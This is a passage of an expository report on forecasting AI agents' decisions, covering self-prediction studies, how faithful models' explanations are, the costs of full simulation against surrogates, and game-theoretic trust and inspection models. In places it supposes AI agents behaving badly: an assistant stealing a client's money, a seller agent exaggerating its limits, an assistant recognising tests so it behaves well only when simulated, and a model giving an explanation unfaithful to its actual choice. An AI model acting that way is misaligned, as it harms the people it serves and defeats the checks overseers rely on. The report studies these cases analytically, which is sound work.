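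These failures limit how much money self-prediction can save. If the answer is short, having an exact copy produce it costs about as much as asking the copy to predict it, and is more accurate. A forecast would save much more on a 40-step run, but the model may be unable to simulate a run that long internally. Newer models that can reason before they forecast may do better than these 2024 models did.

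The advantage also disappeared when the models predicted whether Llama would change its answer after a user challenged it, for example by asking "Are you sure?", a situation that resembles negotiation. Llama was correct 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

### Does a model have special access to itself?

The privileged access hypothesis is the idea that a model can use information about itself that outsiders cannot reliably recover from its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, cites results for and against it.

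One of the strongest positive results comes from Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with an added line such as "Hint: A", then trained Qwen and a Llama model of the same size to predict whether Qwen's answer would change without the hint, and what the new answer would be. Qwen got both parts right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for Llama.

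Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested a much wider range of behaviour in *Would This Change Your Answer?* and found no such advantage. Their system looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses, mostly to real users' prompts, and then edits the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the output of a short function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the system renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

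The task is to predict whether a particular edit would change the target model's behaviour. The researchers trained a copy of Qwen3-8B and a copy of Llama-3.1-8B on the same set of about 24,000 examples of Qwen's behaviour, then repeated the experiment with Llama as the target. In both cases, the model trained on the other's behaviour did as well as the model trained on its own.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the difference from the hint experiment. Privileged access may be fragile and depend on the models and the task. Or a model may need to learn the target's general habits before any private knowledge can help, and this may take more data when the behaviour is so varied. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also reports no consistent advantage when Llama and Qwen models explained themselves rather than each other. The explaining model's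 general ability mattered at least as much as whether it was explaining itself.

Answer length may explain part of the disagreement. The hint experiment concerned the next token of a multiple-choice answer, which a model might be able to simulate internally, while Karvonen, Ong and colleagues used full replies. But length cannot explain all of it, because Binder and colleagues found no advantage when models predicted the effect of hints.

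Part of the dispute is about what counts as introspection. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) propose in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that a model introspects only if its method is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computing or less. They asked four GPT and Gemini models to write a sentence and then judge whether their own temperature setting was high or low. After writing a "crazy" sentence, the models nearly always answered "high", whatever the setting. Their accuracy was no better than chance, and no better than that of other models shown the same sentences.

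This definition suits a predictor well because it compares accuracy for the same amount of compute. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that Binder and colleagues' models may have had privileged access, but point out that the models may simply have simulated their own answers. They think introspection in the strong sense also requires a model to represent its own internal states. A buyer doesn't need that, because it only wants an accurate simulation of the seller's agent.

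General descriptions of how a model behaves may be less useful than forecasts of particular answers. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) concludes that models' descriptions of themselves are generic, and reports no trend towards better self-description in more capable models. If a seller's agent describes itself as "fair but firm", the buyer learns very little about how it would respond to a price of $55.

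### How much a model's explanations help

A model's explanation of one decision can help another model predict its decision in a similar case. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this with 18 models and 7,000 pairs of similar questions. In one set of questions, a model read a description of a patient, predicted whether the patient had heart disease and explained why. A second model then forecast the first model's answer for another patient who differed in at most two respects, such as age, once with the explanation and once without it.

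The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation achieved:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

For example, if an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, the score is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. The 18 models' scores, averaged over five forecasting models, ranged from 11% to 37%. Accuracy rose by 4 to 11 percentage points.

A model's own explanation also helped more than one written by another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues see this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The result is also a practical reason to ask the target model for an explanation instead of having a stronger model guess why it acted as it did.

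The explanations were sometimes badly wrong. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on which model gave the explanation, all five forecasting models made the wrong prediction after reading it. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and explained that, with equal numbers, it would avoid taking action. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

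Training models to explain themselves is not yet a reliable remedy. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues trained models to give the explanations that their system had found. On new cases, the trained models' explanations helped weaker forecasting models but misled stronger ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often false.

Suppose the seller's agent refuses $40 for a lamp priced at $75, and the buyer asks why. If the agent replies that it never goes below two-thirds of the asking price, the buyer can predict that it will accept $55 for the bicycle, since that is 73% of the asking price. But a seller has a reason to exaggerate its limits, while the models in Mayne and colleagues' experiment had nothing to gain by misleading anyone. A company testing its own agent has less reason to worry about this, and each explanation is short, so it adds little to the cost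 of a run.

### A similar model or a stronger one?

A model might predict itself best simply because no other model is as similar to it. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) make this argument in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* against Binder and colleagues, who had not controlled for similarity between models.

Song, Mahowald and Hu compared 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion weights. They asked each model questions such as which of two sentences was better English, then compared its answers with the probabilities that it and the other models gave to the two sentences. In general, the more similar two models were, the better one model's answers matched the other's probabilities. Versions of one model trained from different random starting weights matched each other about as well as they matched themselves. After accounting for similarity, the researchers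 found no advantage for a model predicting itself.

The matches were weak even within a single model, with correlations of at most 0.25 on grammar. The models also had no training in self-prediction, which Binder and colleagues' models had needed, so the result doesn't rule out privileged access in trained models. But if similarity accounts for much of the advantage, a closely related model could forecast the target nearly as well as the target's own model could.

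Li, Guo and colleagues found a similar result in a different task. They trained several models to describe what kinds of text activate particular patterns inside Llama-3.1-8B. Another language model scored the descriptions out of 100.

| Model giving the description | Relation to the target | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Same model | 76.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Version trained to follow instructions | 77.1 |
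| Llama-3-8B | Previous version | 77.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Larger model from the same family | 63.9–74.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Unrelated model of the same size | 70.3 |

The two close relatives did as well as the target itself, while the larger model did worse, partly because its internal states have a different size from the target's. The researchers had to add a layer to translate between them, and training that layer in advance raised the larger model's score from 63.9 to 74.1. A buyer's model that reads only text would not need this layer, so the result is weaker evidence about forecasting an agent's decisions.

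There is also evidence that strong models can forecast a different model without being trained on it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues gave GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, none of which had any training on Gemma, a single transcript from Gemma-3-27B and asked how likely a proposed edit was to change its behaviour. About 80% of the time, they would rate an edit that changed the behaviour as more likely to do so than one that did not. Tools for examining Gemma's internal states did not improve this.

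In the experiments with Qwen and Llama, the small models had about 24,000 training examples but only approached or matched Claude Opus 4.8, which had none. A forecaster that is far more capable than the target can therefore make up for being less similar to it. However, a buyer dealing with an agent built on one of the best available models cannot count on having a much stronger model to forecast it.

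The information a forecaster has about its target can matter as much as which model does the forecasting. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) had language models play hide-and-seek against simple programs, some of which adapted to their opponent's moves. They also trained a small Qwen model to forecast a program's next move. Withholding the program's type and settings made the model's squared error more than four times as large. GPT-5.4 chose the best move in 66.7% of 54 decisions when given only the game's history, and in 96.3% when also given the program's prediction of its move. These programs were much simpler than an AI agent, but the results suggest that a buyer would gain more from seeing the seller's instructions than from switching to a slightly better model.

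Records of the target's decisions can also make up for a lack of similarity. In the earlier experiment, a small Qwen model trained on an agent's actions predicted an unrelated Gemma agent about as well as it predicted an agent from its own family. A buyer with no such records should probably choose a close relative of the seller's model over an unrelated model of similar strength. To choose between a weak relative and a much stronger unrelated model, the buyer needs to test both on decisions the agent has already made. About 100 past offers would usually be enough to tell a forecaster that is right 65% of the time from one that is right 85% of the time.

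## When do the stakes justify a full run?

A copy of the agent usually costs more to run than a surrogate but is often more accurate. Whether the extra accuracy is worth the money depends on the stakes, meaning how much the predictor loses by acting on a wrong forecast instead of a right one.

### The break-even stake

Suppose a method costs c per forecast and is right with probability a, and a wrong forecast loses the predictor S. The method's expected total cost is

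c + (1 − a)S.

The full run has the lower total if

(a_full − a_sur) × S > c_full − c_sur.

The left-hand side is the average loss that the extra accuracy prevents, and the right-hand side is what it costs. The two are equal at the break-even stake:

S* = (c_full − c_sur) / (a_full − a_sur).

Suppose the full run is right 95% of the time and the surrogate 80%. If the full run costs $5 and the surrogate 5 cents, the break-even stake is $4.95 / 0.15, or $33. If the full run costs $168, as GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack on AISI's network did, and the surrogate costs $1, the break-even stake is $167 / 0.15, or about $1,113.

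These accuracies are assumptions, and the result depends heavily on the gap between them.

| Full run is right | Surrogate is right | Break-even, $5 against $0.05 | Break-even, $168 against $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 80% | $26 | $879 |
| 95% | 80% | $33 | $1,113 |
| 95% | 90% | $99 | $3,340 |
| 82% | 80% | $248 | $8,350 |
| 82% | 85% | Never | Never |

The 82% in the last two rows is how often one run of an exact copy correctly predicts a yes-or-no choice that the target makes the same way in 90% of its runs. For one run of the copy to be right 95% of the time, the target would have to make the same choice in about 97% of its runs.

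For short forecasts, a full run is worthwhile even when little money is at stake. Simulating one reply from the seller's agent costs about 3.6 cents on Astra and 0.9 cents on Sol. If Astra is right 95% of the time and Sol 80%, the full run pays for itself once a mistake costs more than 18 cents. For the 40-step run with caching, which costs $2.43 on Astra and $0.61 on Sol, the break-even point is about $12. A buyer who misjudges the seller of a $75 bicycle might lose around $10, so the choice would be close.

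*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) uses the same rule to choose between models, and calls the cost of a mistake the "price of error". It compared three reasoning models with three non-reasoning models on 500 hard mathematics questions. The reasoning models cost 10 to 100 times as much per question, but were the better choice once a wrong answer cost more than 20 cents (the paper's abstract says 1 cent). The experiment shows that even a small cost per error can outweigh the extra cost of computing, but it measured correct answers rather than how well a model predicts a target agent, so it doesn't show that full runs are usually worth buying.

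The stake can be hard to estimate. Zellinger and Thomson put the cost of a mistaken medical diagnosis at $333 by multiplying an average malpractice payout of about $500,000 by the chance that an error leads to a lawsuit, roughly 1 in 1,500. That would justify the $5 run in the first example but not the $168 run. However, the estimate includes only the cost of lawsuits. A hospital that also counted the harm to the patient would get a much larger figure.

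### Forecasts that cannot change the choice

The rule assumes that the predictor acts on the forecast. Even an accurate forecast is worth nothing if the predictor would do the same thing regardless. CAWCR, an Australian centre for weather and climate research, gives the example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season. In the bicycle sale, the buyer's agent could still accept the $65 counter-offer after the seller's agent refused $55, so predicting the refusal would have saved it little more than a message. A forecast would have been worth more if a refused offer had ended the negotiation.

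Alice's choice about Bobble's AI assistant shows how to work out the value. If she trusts the assistant with her $100,000 and it cooperates, she and Bobble each gain $25,000. If it steals, she loses the $100,000 and Bobble gains $150,000. If she walks out, neither gains anything. When the chance of theft is d, trusting the assistant gives her an average of

25(1 − d) − 100d = 25 − 125d

thousand dollars, which is positive as long as d is below 20%. News that raises her estimate from 5% to 15% makes the deal less attractive but doesn't change what she should do.

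The predictor should also compare both methods with a guess from base rates, which costs almost nothing. In the $168 example, if the target makes its usual choice 78% of the time, the predictor should guess that choice when the stake is below $50, use the surrogate between $50 and $1,113, and pay for the full run above that. If the target makes its usual choice 90% of the time, guessing is better than using the surrogate at any stake, and the full run is worth its cost only when the stake is above $3,360.

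Accuracy alone can mislead when some mistakes cost more than others. If 7% of assistants steal, Alice is right 93% of the time by trusting all of them. A forecast that is right only 80% of the time can still save her money, because trusting a thief costs her $100,000, while walking out on an honest assistant costs her $25,000 in lost profit.

Weather forecasters have a precise test for such cases. They consider a user who can pay C for protection, or risk losing L if bad weather comes. Measured against the $25,000 Alice would make from an honest assistant, walking out costs her $25,000 and being robbed costs her $125,000, so her ratio r = C/L is 0.2. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, shows that a forecast beats never taking protection only if

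H/F > (r / (1 − r)) × ((1 − s) / s).

Here s is the base rate of the bad event, H is the share of bad events that the forecast catches, and F is the share of harmless cases that trigger a false alarm. With s = 7%, the right-hand side is 3.3. A forecast that is right about 80% of thieves and 80% of honest assistants has H/F = 0.8/0.2 = 4, which exceeds 3.3, and it is worth $950 to Alice. At 75% accuracy for both groups, H/F is 3 and the forecast is worth nothing, because even after a warning the chance of theft is only 18%. At 95%, it is worth about $5,490.

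These figures are averages, and a person risking their life savings may care more about the worst case. In Stephenson's example of a month of daily warnings about a rare hazard, a forecaster would accept false alarms on 8% of harmless days to get the lowest average loss, but on 23% to limit the loss in unusually bad months.

### Paying for several runs

If the target's choices are partly random, Alice needs to know whether the chance of theft is above 20%, and she can't learn that from one run of the copy. An assistant that steals 30% of the time would behave well in most single runs, but the chance that it would get through ten runs without stealing is only about 3%.

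Weather centres face the same problem and run their models many times from slightly different starting conditions. In *Predictability and economic value*, Richardson compared a single forecast of rain five days ahead with the share of runs that predicted rain. The single forecast gave users with a C/L of about 0.3 up to 40% of the benefit of a perfect forecast, but gave no benefit to those with a C/L below 0.2 or above 0.6. The share of runs was more useful to everyone and helped a wider range of users, because they could treat it as the probability of rain and take protection when it exceeded their own C/L.

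More runs bring diminishing returns. In an idealised calculation, Richardson found that going from 10 runs to 50 helped all users. Beyond 50, the gains for a rare event went mainly to users with a low C/L, the ratio of the cost of protection to the loss it would prevent.

The break-even rule applies to each extra set of runs. For a seller's agent that accepts 70% of the time, predicting from the majority of five runs instead of a single run raises accuracy from 58% to 63.5%. At $5 per run, the four extra runs cost $20, so they are worth buying only if a mistake costs more than about $365. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that appears in 1% of runs, a tester needs 299 runs, which would cost about $1,500 at $5 each or about $50,000 at $168 each.

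### Waiting and deadlines

If each hour of delay costs the predictor w, and the full run takes t hours longer than the surrogate, the break-even stake becomes

S* = (c_full − c_sur + wt) / (a_full − a_sur).

The $168 run took 15.4 hours. If the surrogate is almost instant and waiting costs $10 an hour, the delay adds $154 to the price difference and raises the break-even stake from $1,113 to about $2,140.

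Zellinger and Thomson found that delay had a much larger effect in their experiment, where computing was cheap. When waiting was priced at up to $5 a minute, reasoning models were generally the better choice only if a wrong answer cost more than $10. At $10 a minute, that threshold rose to $100.

A deadline can rule out the full run at any stake. If the run might not finish in time, the predictor has to average its accuracy with that of the fallback. Suppose the run has a 50% chance of finishing before another buyer bids, and the predictor otherwise has to guess from base rates, which gives the right answer 78% of the time. Overall accuracy is then 86.5% instead of 95%, and the break-even stake against the $1 surrogate rises to about $2,570, even if waiting costs nothing.

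### When the target can respond

So far, the chance of theft has been fixed. But Bobble chooses how its assistant behaves, and may take into account how likely Alice is to check. Kovařík and colleagues model this as a simulation game. They take an ordinary two-player game and give one player, the simulator, the extra option of paying c to learn what the other player will do and then making the best response. With Alice as the simulator and c at $7,000, the payoffs are as follows, in thousands of dollars, with hers first.

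| | Assistant cooperates | Assistant steals |
|---|---|---|
| Trust without simulating | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Walk out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Simulate, then decide | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Without the bottom row, Bobble does better by stealing whenever Alice trusts it, so she walks out.

Kovařík and colleagues define the value of information of simulation as what the simulator can expect by responding to each of the other player's actions separately, minus what it can expect from the best single action chosen in advance. If the other player takes action b with probability π(b), and u(a, b) is the simulator's payoff from action a, this is

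Σ π(b) max_a u(a, b) − max_a Σ π(b) u(a, b), with both sums taken over b.

For Alice, it depends on the chance of theft:

| Chance of theft | Best choice without simulating | Value of simulating |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Trust | $0 |
| 7% | Trust | $7,000 |
| 20% | Either | $20,000 |
| 72% | Walk out | $7,000 |
| 100% | Walk out | $0 |

Simulation is worth most to Alice when she is undecided, and nothing when she already knows what Bobble will do. This is why an arrangement where Bobble is always honest isn't stable. If Bobble were always honest, Alice would save the $7,000 cost of simulation and trust it without checking, and Bobble could then gain by stealing.

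Alice and Bobble can settle on a mixture, with each choosing at random between two options. Alice will mix simulating and trusting blindly only if both give her the same average payoff. In thousands of dollars, simulating gives 25(1 − d) − 7 and trusting gives 25 − 125d, where d is the probability that Bobble steals. These are equal when d is 7%. Bobble will mix cooperating and stealing only if they also have equal average payoffs. Cooperating always earns 25, while stealing earns 150 if Alice trusts blindly and nothing if she simulates, so she must trust blindly one time in six and simulate otherwise. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble $25,000.

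The game also still has a bad equilibrium, in which Bobble steals at least 72% of the time and Alice walks out without simulating. But Kovařík and colleagues prove that the improvement extends to every game in which lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation, apart from certain games with ties. In these games, cheap enough simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players than any they had without it. The proof assumes that simulation reveals the simulated player's actual move, including the result of any random draw.

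Economists had already studied a related problem, in which one player commits to a move and the other must pay to see it. Morgan and Vardy (2013) found that in many standard games, even a small cost of looking gives both players the same payoffs they would get if looking were impossible. *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) reports that slight errors in what the second player sees also remove the first player's advantage. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, object that these results depend on the second player being completely certain of the first player's move before looking. Real players are nearly always a little unsure, so they have some reason to look. If Alice believes that 8% of companies in Bobble's position would steal no matter what she did, she has a reason to simulate even if all the others are honest. Her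 checks then give the others a reason to stay honest.

### Why cheaper simulation need not be used more often

If the price of simulation fell from $7,000 to $3,500, Alice would still simulate five times in six in equilibrium, because that rate depends only on Bobble's payoffs. Bobble's behaviour would change instead, and the chance of theft would fall from 7% to 3.5%. If Alice could simulate the assistant for $2.43, the price of the 40-step run, the chance of theft would fall to about 1 in 41,000.

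Alice therefore gets the whole benefit of a lower price. When the price halves, her average gain rises from $16,250 to about $20,600, while Bobble's stays at $25,000. If stealing brought Bobble $300,000 instead of $150,000, Alice would have to simulate more often, 11 times in 12, to keep it honest.

Kovařík and colleagues prove a general version of this. As the cost of simulation changes, the simulator's strategy can stay the same except at a limited number of breakpoints, where the equilibrium changes abruptly. Between breakpoints, the simulated player's strategy changes linearly with the cost. In the trust game, one breakpoint is at $20,000, the most simulation can be worth to Alice. Above that price she never simulates, and the deal collapses.

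Bobble therefore has a reason to keep the price below $20,000. In their later paper, Kovařík and colleagues suggest that such a company might make its agent easier to analyse, or pay part of the cost. They doubt it could make simulation free, because Alice would be tempted to do a careless job and keep some of the money.

The same logic appears in the inspection game, a standard model of law enforcement. In the version in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025), a citizen gains g from a crime and loses p if caught, while an inspector loses k by inspecting and gains r for catching a criminal. In equilibrium, the crime rate is k/r and the inspection rate is g/p, so harsher penalties reduce inspections and leave crime unchanged. Bobble gains 125 more by stealing than by cooperating and loses 150 if Alice catches it. Alice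 loses 7 by simulating and avoids a loss of 100 if she catches Bobble stealing. In equilibrium, Bobble therefore steals 7% of the time and Alice simulates 125/150, or five-sixths, of the time.

Real populations may not settle at these rates. Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated citizens and inspectors who copy more successful members of their own group. In very large groups, crime and inspection rose and fell in cycles around the equilibrium. In smaller groups, one behaviour eventually took over by chance, and high penalties made crime more likely to die out. Penalties only slightly larger than the gain from crime also worked well, while intermediate ones worked worst. Companies that adjust their agents by trial and error might therefore respond to simulation differently from Alice and Bobble, who both work out the equilibrium by reasoning.

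### When simulation does harm

The ability to simulate can leave both players worse off, as in the earlier example of profits kept behind a password. In Kovařík and colleagues' original version, a joint business would earn each partner 100. With 456,976 possible passwords and a payoff of −999 for a wrong guess, nobody would try to guess. But if one partner can learn the password through a simulation that costs less than 100, she does better by stealing, which earns her 200 minus that cost. The other partner therefore refuses to start the business, and neither earns the 100.

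In other games, simulation helps one player at the other's expense. If one player's gain is always the other's loss, only the simulator can benefit. But even free simulation can hurt the simulator. In another of the paper's games, the simulated player has one move that is best for it whatever the other does. Without simulation, it makes that move and gets 1, while the simulator gets 2. If it expects to be simulated, it can switch to its other move. The simulator sees this and makes its best response, which gives the simulator 1 and the simulated player 2. The simulator would have done better if the other player knew that it couldn't simulate.

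Kovařík and colleagues prove that determining whether simulation will help in an arbitrary game is computationally hard. The task is much easier if simulation takes few resources and no two outcomes have exactly the same payoff, since the time needed to find every equilibrium then grows only in proportion to the size of the payoff table. In some games, both players do best when simulation takes some resources, but not so many that it isn't worth using.

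### If the simulation can be wrong

Kovařík and colleagues assume that simulation is perfectly reliable and leave errors to future work. The following calculation extends their trust game as an illustration and is not a published result. Suppose Alice's simulation gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether or not the assistant is honest, and she acts on the answer. Bobble knows e but can't affect when the errors happen.

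Let s be the chance that Alice simulates rather than trusting blindly. An honest assistant now loses the deal when a simulation wrongly accuses it, so cooperating earns 25(1 − es). Stealing succeeds unless a simulation catches it, and earns 150(1 − (1 − e)s). The two are equal when

s = 125 / (150 − 175e).

Simulating and trusting blindly are equally good for Alice when the chance of theft is

d = (7 + 25e) / (100 − 75e).

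| Chance that the simulation is wrong | Alice simulates | Bobble steals | Alice's average gain | Bobble's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83% | 7.0% | $16,250 | $25,000 |
| 5% | 88% | 8.6% | $14,290 | $23,890 |
| 10% | 94% | 10.3% | $12,160 | $22,640 |
| More than 14.3% | Never | At least 20–40%, depending on the error rate | $0 | $0 |

Small errors do limited damage: Alice simulates more often, Bobble steals slightly more often, and both earn less. But when the error rate e reaches one in seven, Alice has to simulate every time. Above that rate, Bobble earns more by stealing than by cooperating even if she always simulates, because 150e is greater than 25(1 − e). Alice then walks out, and lowering the cost of simulation would not change her decision, because the one-in-seven threshold depends only on Bobble's payoffs.

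If 7% of assistants stole whatever Alice did, the full run's 95% accuracy would be worth about $4,540 more to her than the surrogate's 80%. When Bobble can respond, the surrogate's 20% error rate is too high to keep it honest, so Alice gains nothing from using the surrogate. With the full run, at $5 per run, she can gain about $23,370 on average, provided the two sides settle on the better equilibrium. If the target can respond, a small improvement in accuracy may therefore be worth far more than the break-even rule implies, but only if it brings the error rate below the limit for keeping the target honest.

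Missed thefts and false alarms also have different effects, and inspection games usually treat them separately. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) reviews models, including work by Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, in which an inspector has one probability of missing a violation and another of raising a false alarm. Their survey, *Inspection games* (2002), treats inspection as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing, which has the same two errors.

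In the trust game, Alice can keep Bobble honest only if 150m is at most 25(1 − f), where m is the share of thieves the simulation misses and f is the share of honest assistants it wrongly accuses. With no false alarms, the simulation can miss up to one thief in six. If it misses only 5%, Bobble would still have a reason to cooperate even if it wrongly accused 70% of honest assistants, although Alice would then lose most of her honest deals.

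An assistant that can recognise a test could escape detection every time. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* gives the example of Volkswagen, which sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests. A copy of such an assistant would behave well in every simulation Alice ran, so a full run would be useless to her, even if it reproduced the model exactly.

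## How can cheap and full simulation be combined?

A predictor can run the surrogate first and use the full copy only in doubtful cases, or it can run the full copy and stop once the outcome is clear. Both methods can forecast a single decision, such as whether the seller's agent will take $55. Other methods combine many surrogate runs with a few full-copy runs to estimate how often an agent accepts such offers, but they don't predict whether it will accept this one.

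### Escalating the doubtful cases

Under escalation, the predictor runs the surrogate on every case and adds a full run only if the surrogate is unsure or a mistake would be expensive. If it escalates a share p of its cases, the average cost of a forecast is

c_sur + p × c_full,

and the chance that the forecast is right is

(1 − p) × a_kept + p × a_esc.

Here a_kept is the surrogate's accuracy on the cases it handles alone, and a_esc is the full copy's accuracy on the cases passed to it.

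The surrogate in the earlier example costs 5 cents and is right 80% of the time, while the full run costs $5 and is right 95% of the time. Suppose the surrogate has low confidence in 30% of cases, and that in those cases it is right half the time and the full run is right 90% of the time. The surrogate is then right in about 93% of the other cases. Using the full run only for the low-confidence cases gives 92% accuracy at an average cost of $1.55. Using it for a random 30% of cases would cost the same but give only 84.5% accuracy.

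The stakes determine which cases to escalate from the surrogate to the copy. In the unsure cases, running the copy after the surrogate adds 40 percentage points of accuracy, which is worthwhile if more than $12.50 is at stake. In the others it adds only about four points, so the break-even stake rises to about $117. Above $117, the predictor should run the copy every time and skip the surrogate.

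According to *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), a study of automated scoring in education, escalating a small model's low-confidence cases to a large model helps only if the small model does worse on those cases than on others and the large model does better on them than the small one. In all three model families tested, the large model agreed with human scorers more than the small model did on the escalated cases. The Claude pair escalated only 7% of cases and came closest to the large model's accuracy, at nearly the small model's cost. The GPT pair escalated 47%, including many fairly easy cases, and gained less per escalated case.

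Passing more cases to later models can reduce accuracy. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a chain of models that look for false or unsupported content. The first model was the most accurate overall, so passing a case on could help only if a later model did better on the doubtful cases. For three kinds of error, accuracy peaked when the first model passed on 20–30% of cases. For another kind, passing on any cases reduced accuracy.

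A full run also adds little if the surrogate's prediction is uncertain because the agent's own choice is close to random. It helps when the uncertainty comes from missing information about the agent.

### Mistakes the surrogate is sure of

In the example, 5% of all forecasts are mistakes that the surrogate made with high confidence. A more accurate copy would not correct them, because the copy never runs on those cases.

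In *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Mudgal (2026) tested models with up to 1 billion weights. In 32 of 35 combinations of models and question sets, the small model's token probabilities were close to 100% whether its answer was right or wrong. Asking the same question five times and checking whether the answers agreed was a better way to detect errors. On one question, a small Qwen model answered "D" with apparent certainty, but five more attempts gave D, A, B, D and C. Because these answers disagreed, the system passed the question to a larger Qwen model, which correctly chose B.

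These two results are hard to reconcile, since a model almost certain of "D" should rarely give four different answers in five attempts. The finding about token probabilities may therefore depend partly on how Mudgal measured them. But repeated sampling can also miss errors. Gemma 3 1B's mistakes never triggered escalation because it gave the same wrong answers every time.

Escalation based on repeated answers raised accuracy by an average of 22 percentage points with a strong larger model from another family, and by 6.8 points with a larger model from the same family. Each test had only 20 to 50 questions. The method used about 640 tokens per question, compared with 2 to 120 for a single answer. The extra tokens may not matter for a predictor, because five runs of a 5-cent surrogate cost 25 cents, while a full run costs $5.

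A less accurate surrogate can work best for escalation. Zellinger and Thomson got better results with Llama 3.1 405B as the first model, even though it performed poorly alone, because it was better at checking its own answers.

A larger model can also check the surrogate's work. *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025) points out that checking an answer costs much less than writing one. At Astra's prices, reading the 88,000-token record of a surrogate's 40-step run would cost about 70 cents, compared with $2.43 for a full run with caching. The result is only the larger model's judgment of the run, without the guarantee that the check in speculative decoding provides.

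### Stopping the copy early

*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that made its only change to the source code, a correct one-line fix, at step 23 of a 45-step run. It spent the remaining steps testing. A predictor that recognised the fix could have stopped the run about halfway through.

One system uses two small statistical models trained on other agents' past runs of the same tasks. One model estimates the chance that a run will succeed, and the other estimates the chance that it will fail. The models update these estimates after every step, using information such as the number of edits, the errors so far and the text of the agent's actions. If either chance passes a set threshold, the system stops the run and records the predicted result.

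Shi and colleagues tested the system on more than 21,000 runs, always with agents that they had left out of the training data. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, a 95% threshold stopped 35% of runs early, and 95% of those predictions were right. Lower thresholds saved more but made more mistakes:

| Threshold | Steps saved | Input tokens saved | Average error in an agent's success rate |
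|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 63% | 82% | 4.1 points |
| 90% | 43% | 55% | 2.3 points |
| 95% | 26% | 33% | 1.1 points |
| 97% | 17% | 22% | 0.6 points |

Stopping a run early cuts input tokens by a larger share than steps, because an agent rereads the most text at the end of a run. Stopping the 40-step Astra run after 20 steps would cut its cost from $2.43 to $1.09 with caching, and from $16.48 to $5.04 without.

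The last column overstates how reliable the system is for someone who needs one forecast. At the 75% threshold, the system predicted roughly one run in ten wrongly, but the false successes and false failures partly cancelled out in the success rate.

Failure was generally easier to predict than success. On two other sets of tasks, Toolathlon and TerminalBench, about 89% to 97% of predicted failures were correct at the recommended thresholds. On Toolathlon, the system almost never predicted success with confidence. On TerminalBench, only 69% of predicted successes were correct when the training data included no runs that used the same software around the model.

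The method needs a set of finished runs with known results, and it predicts only success or failure. Shi and colleagues recommend it for comparing versions of an agent during development, but not for final scores. When applied to a copy, it forecasts how the copy's run will end, but the target's run may end differently. A company that can watch the target could apply the method to the target's run, without a copy.

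### Correcting a cheap estimate with a few full runs

Suppose a company wants to know how often its selling agent will accept a customer's first offer. It has 2,000 sample conversations. Running a surrogate on all of them, at 5 cents each, costs $100 and gives an acceptance rate of 64%, but the surrogate may be biased. Running the full copy on a random 100 costs $243. The copy accepts in 70 of them, but with so few runs the standard error is 4.6 percentage points.

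On the same 100 conversations, the surrogate accepts only 60% of the time, compared with 64% overall. The sample therefore probably contains slightly too many bad offers, and 70% is too low. The method of control variates corrects for this:

corrected rate = F − λ(G_sample − G_all).

F is the full copy's rate, the two Gs are the surrogate's rates, and λ sets the size of the correction. The best λ is the covariance between the two models' decisions divided by the variance of the surrogate's decisions. If both accept in 58 of the 100 conversations, the covariance is 0.58 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.16 and the variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so λ is 0.67. The corrected rate is 0.70 + 0.67 × 0.04, or 72.7%.

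If the company knows the surrogate's overall rate exactly, the variance of the corrected rate is

Var(F) − 2λ Cov(F, G) + λ² Var(G),

where G is the surrogate's rate in the sample. At the best λ, this equals (1 − ρ²) Var(F), where ρ is the correlation between the two models' decisions. *The Value of Information in Resource-Constrained Pricing* (2026) gives the resulting reductions: 25% for a correlation of 0.5, 49% for 0.7 and 81% for 0.9. With these correlations, 100 full runs are as informative as 133, 196 and 526 runs without a surrogate.

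A constant bias in the surrogate doesn't affect the combined estimate, because the correction uses only the difference between two of the surrogate's averages. A surrogate that accepts too rarely but responds to the same things as the target is therefore better than one with the right average but a weak correlation with the target.

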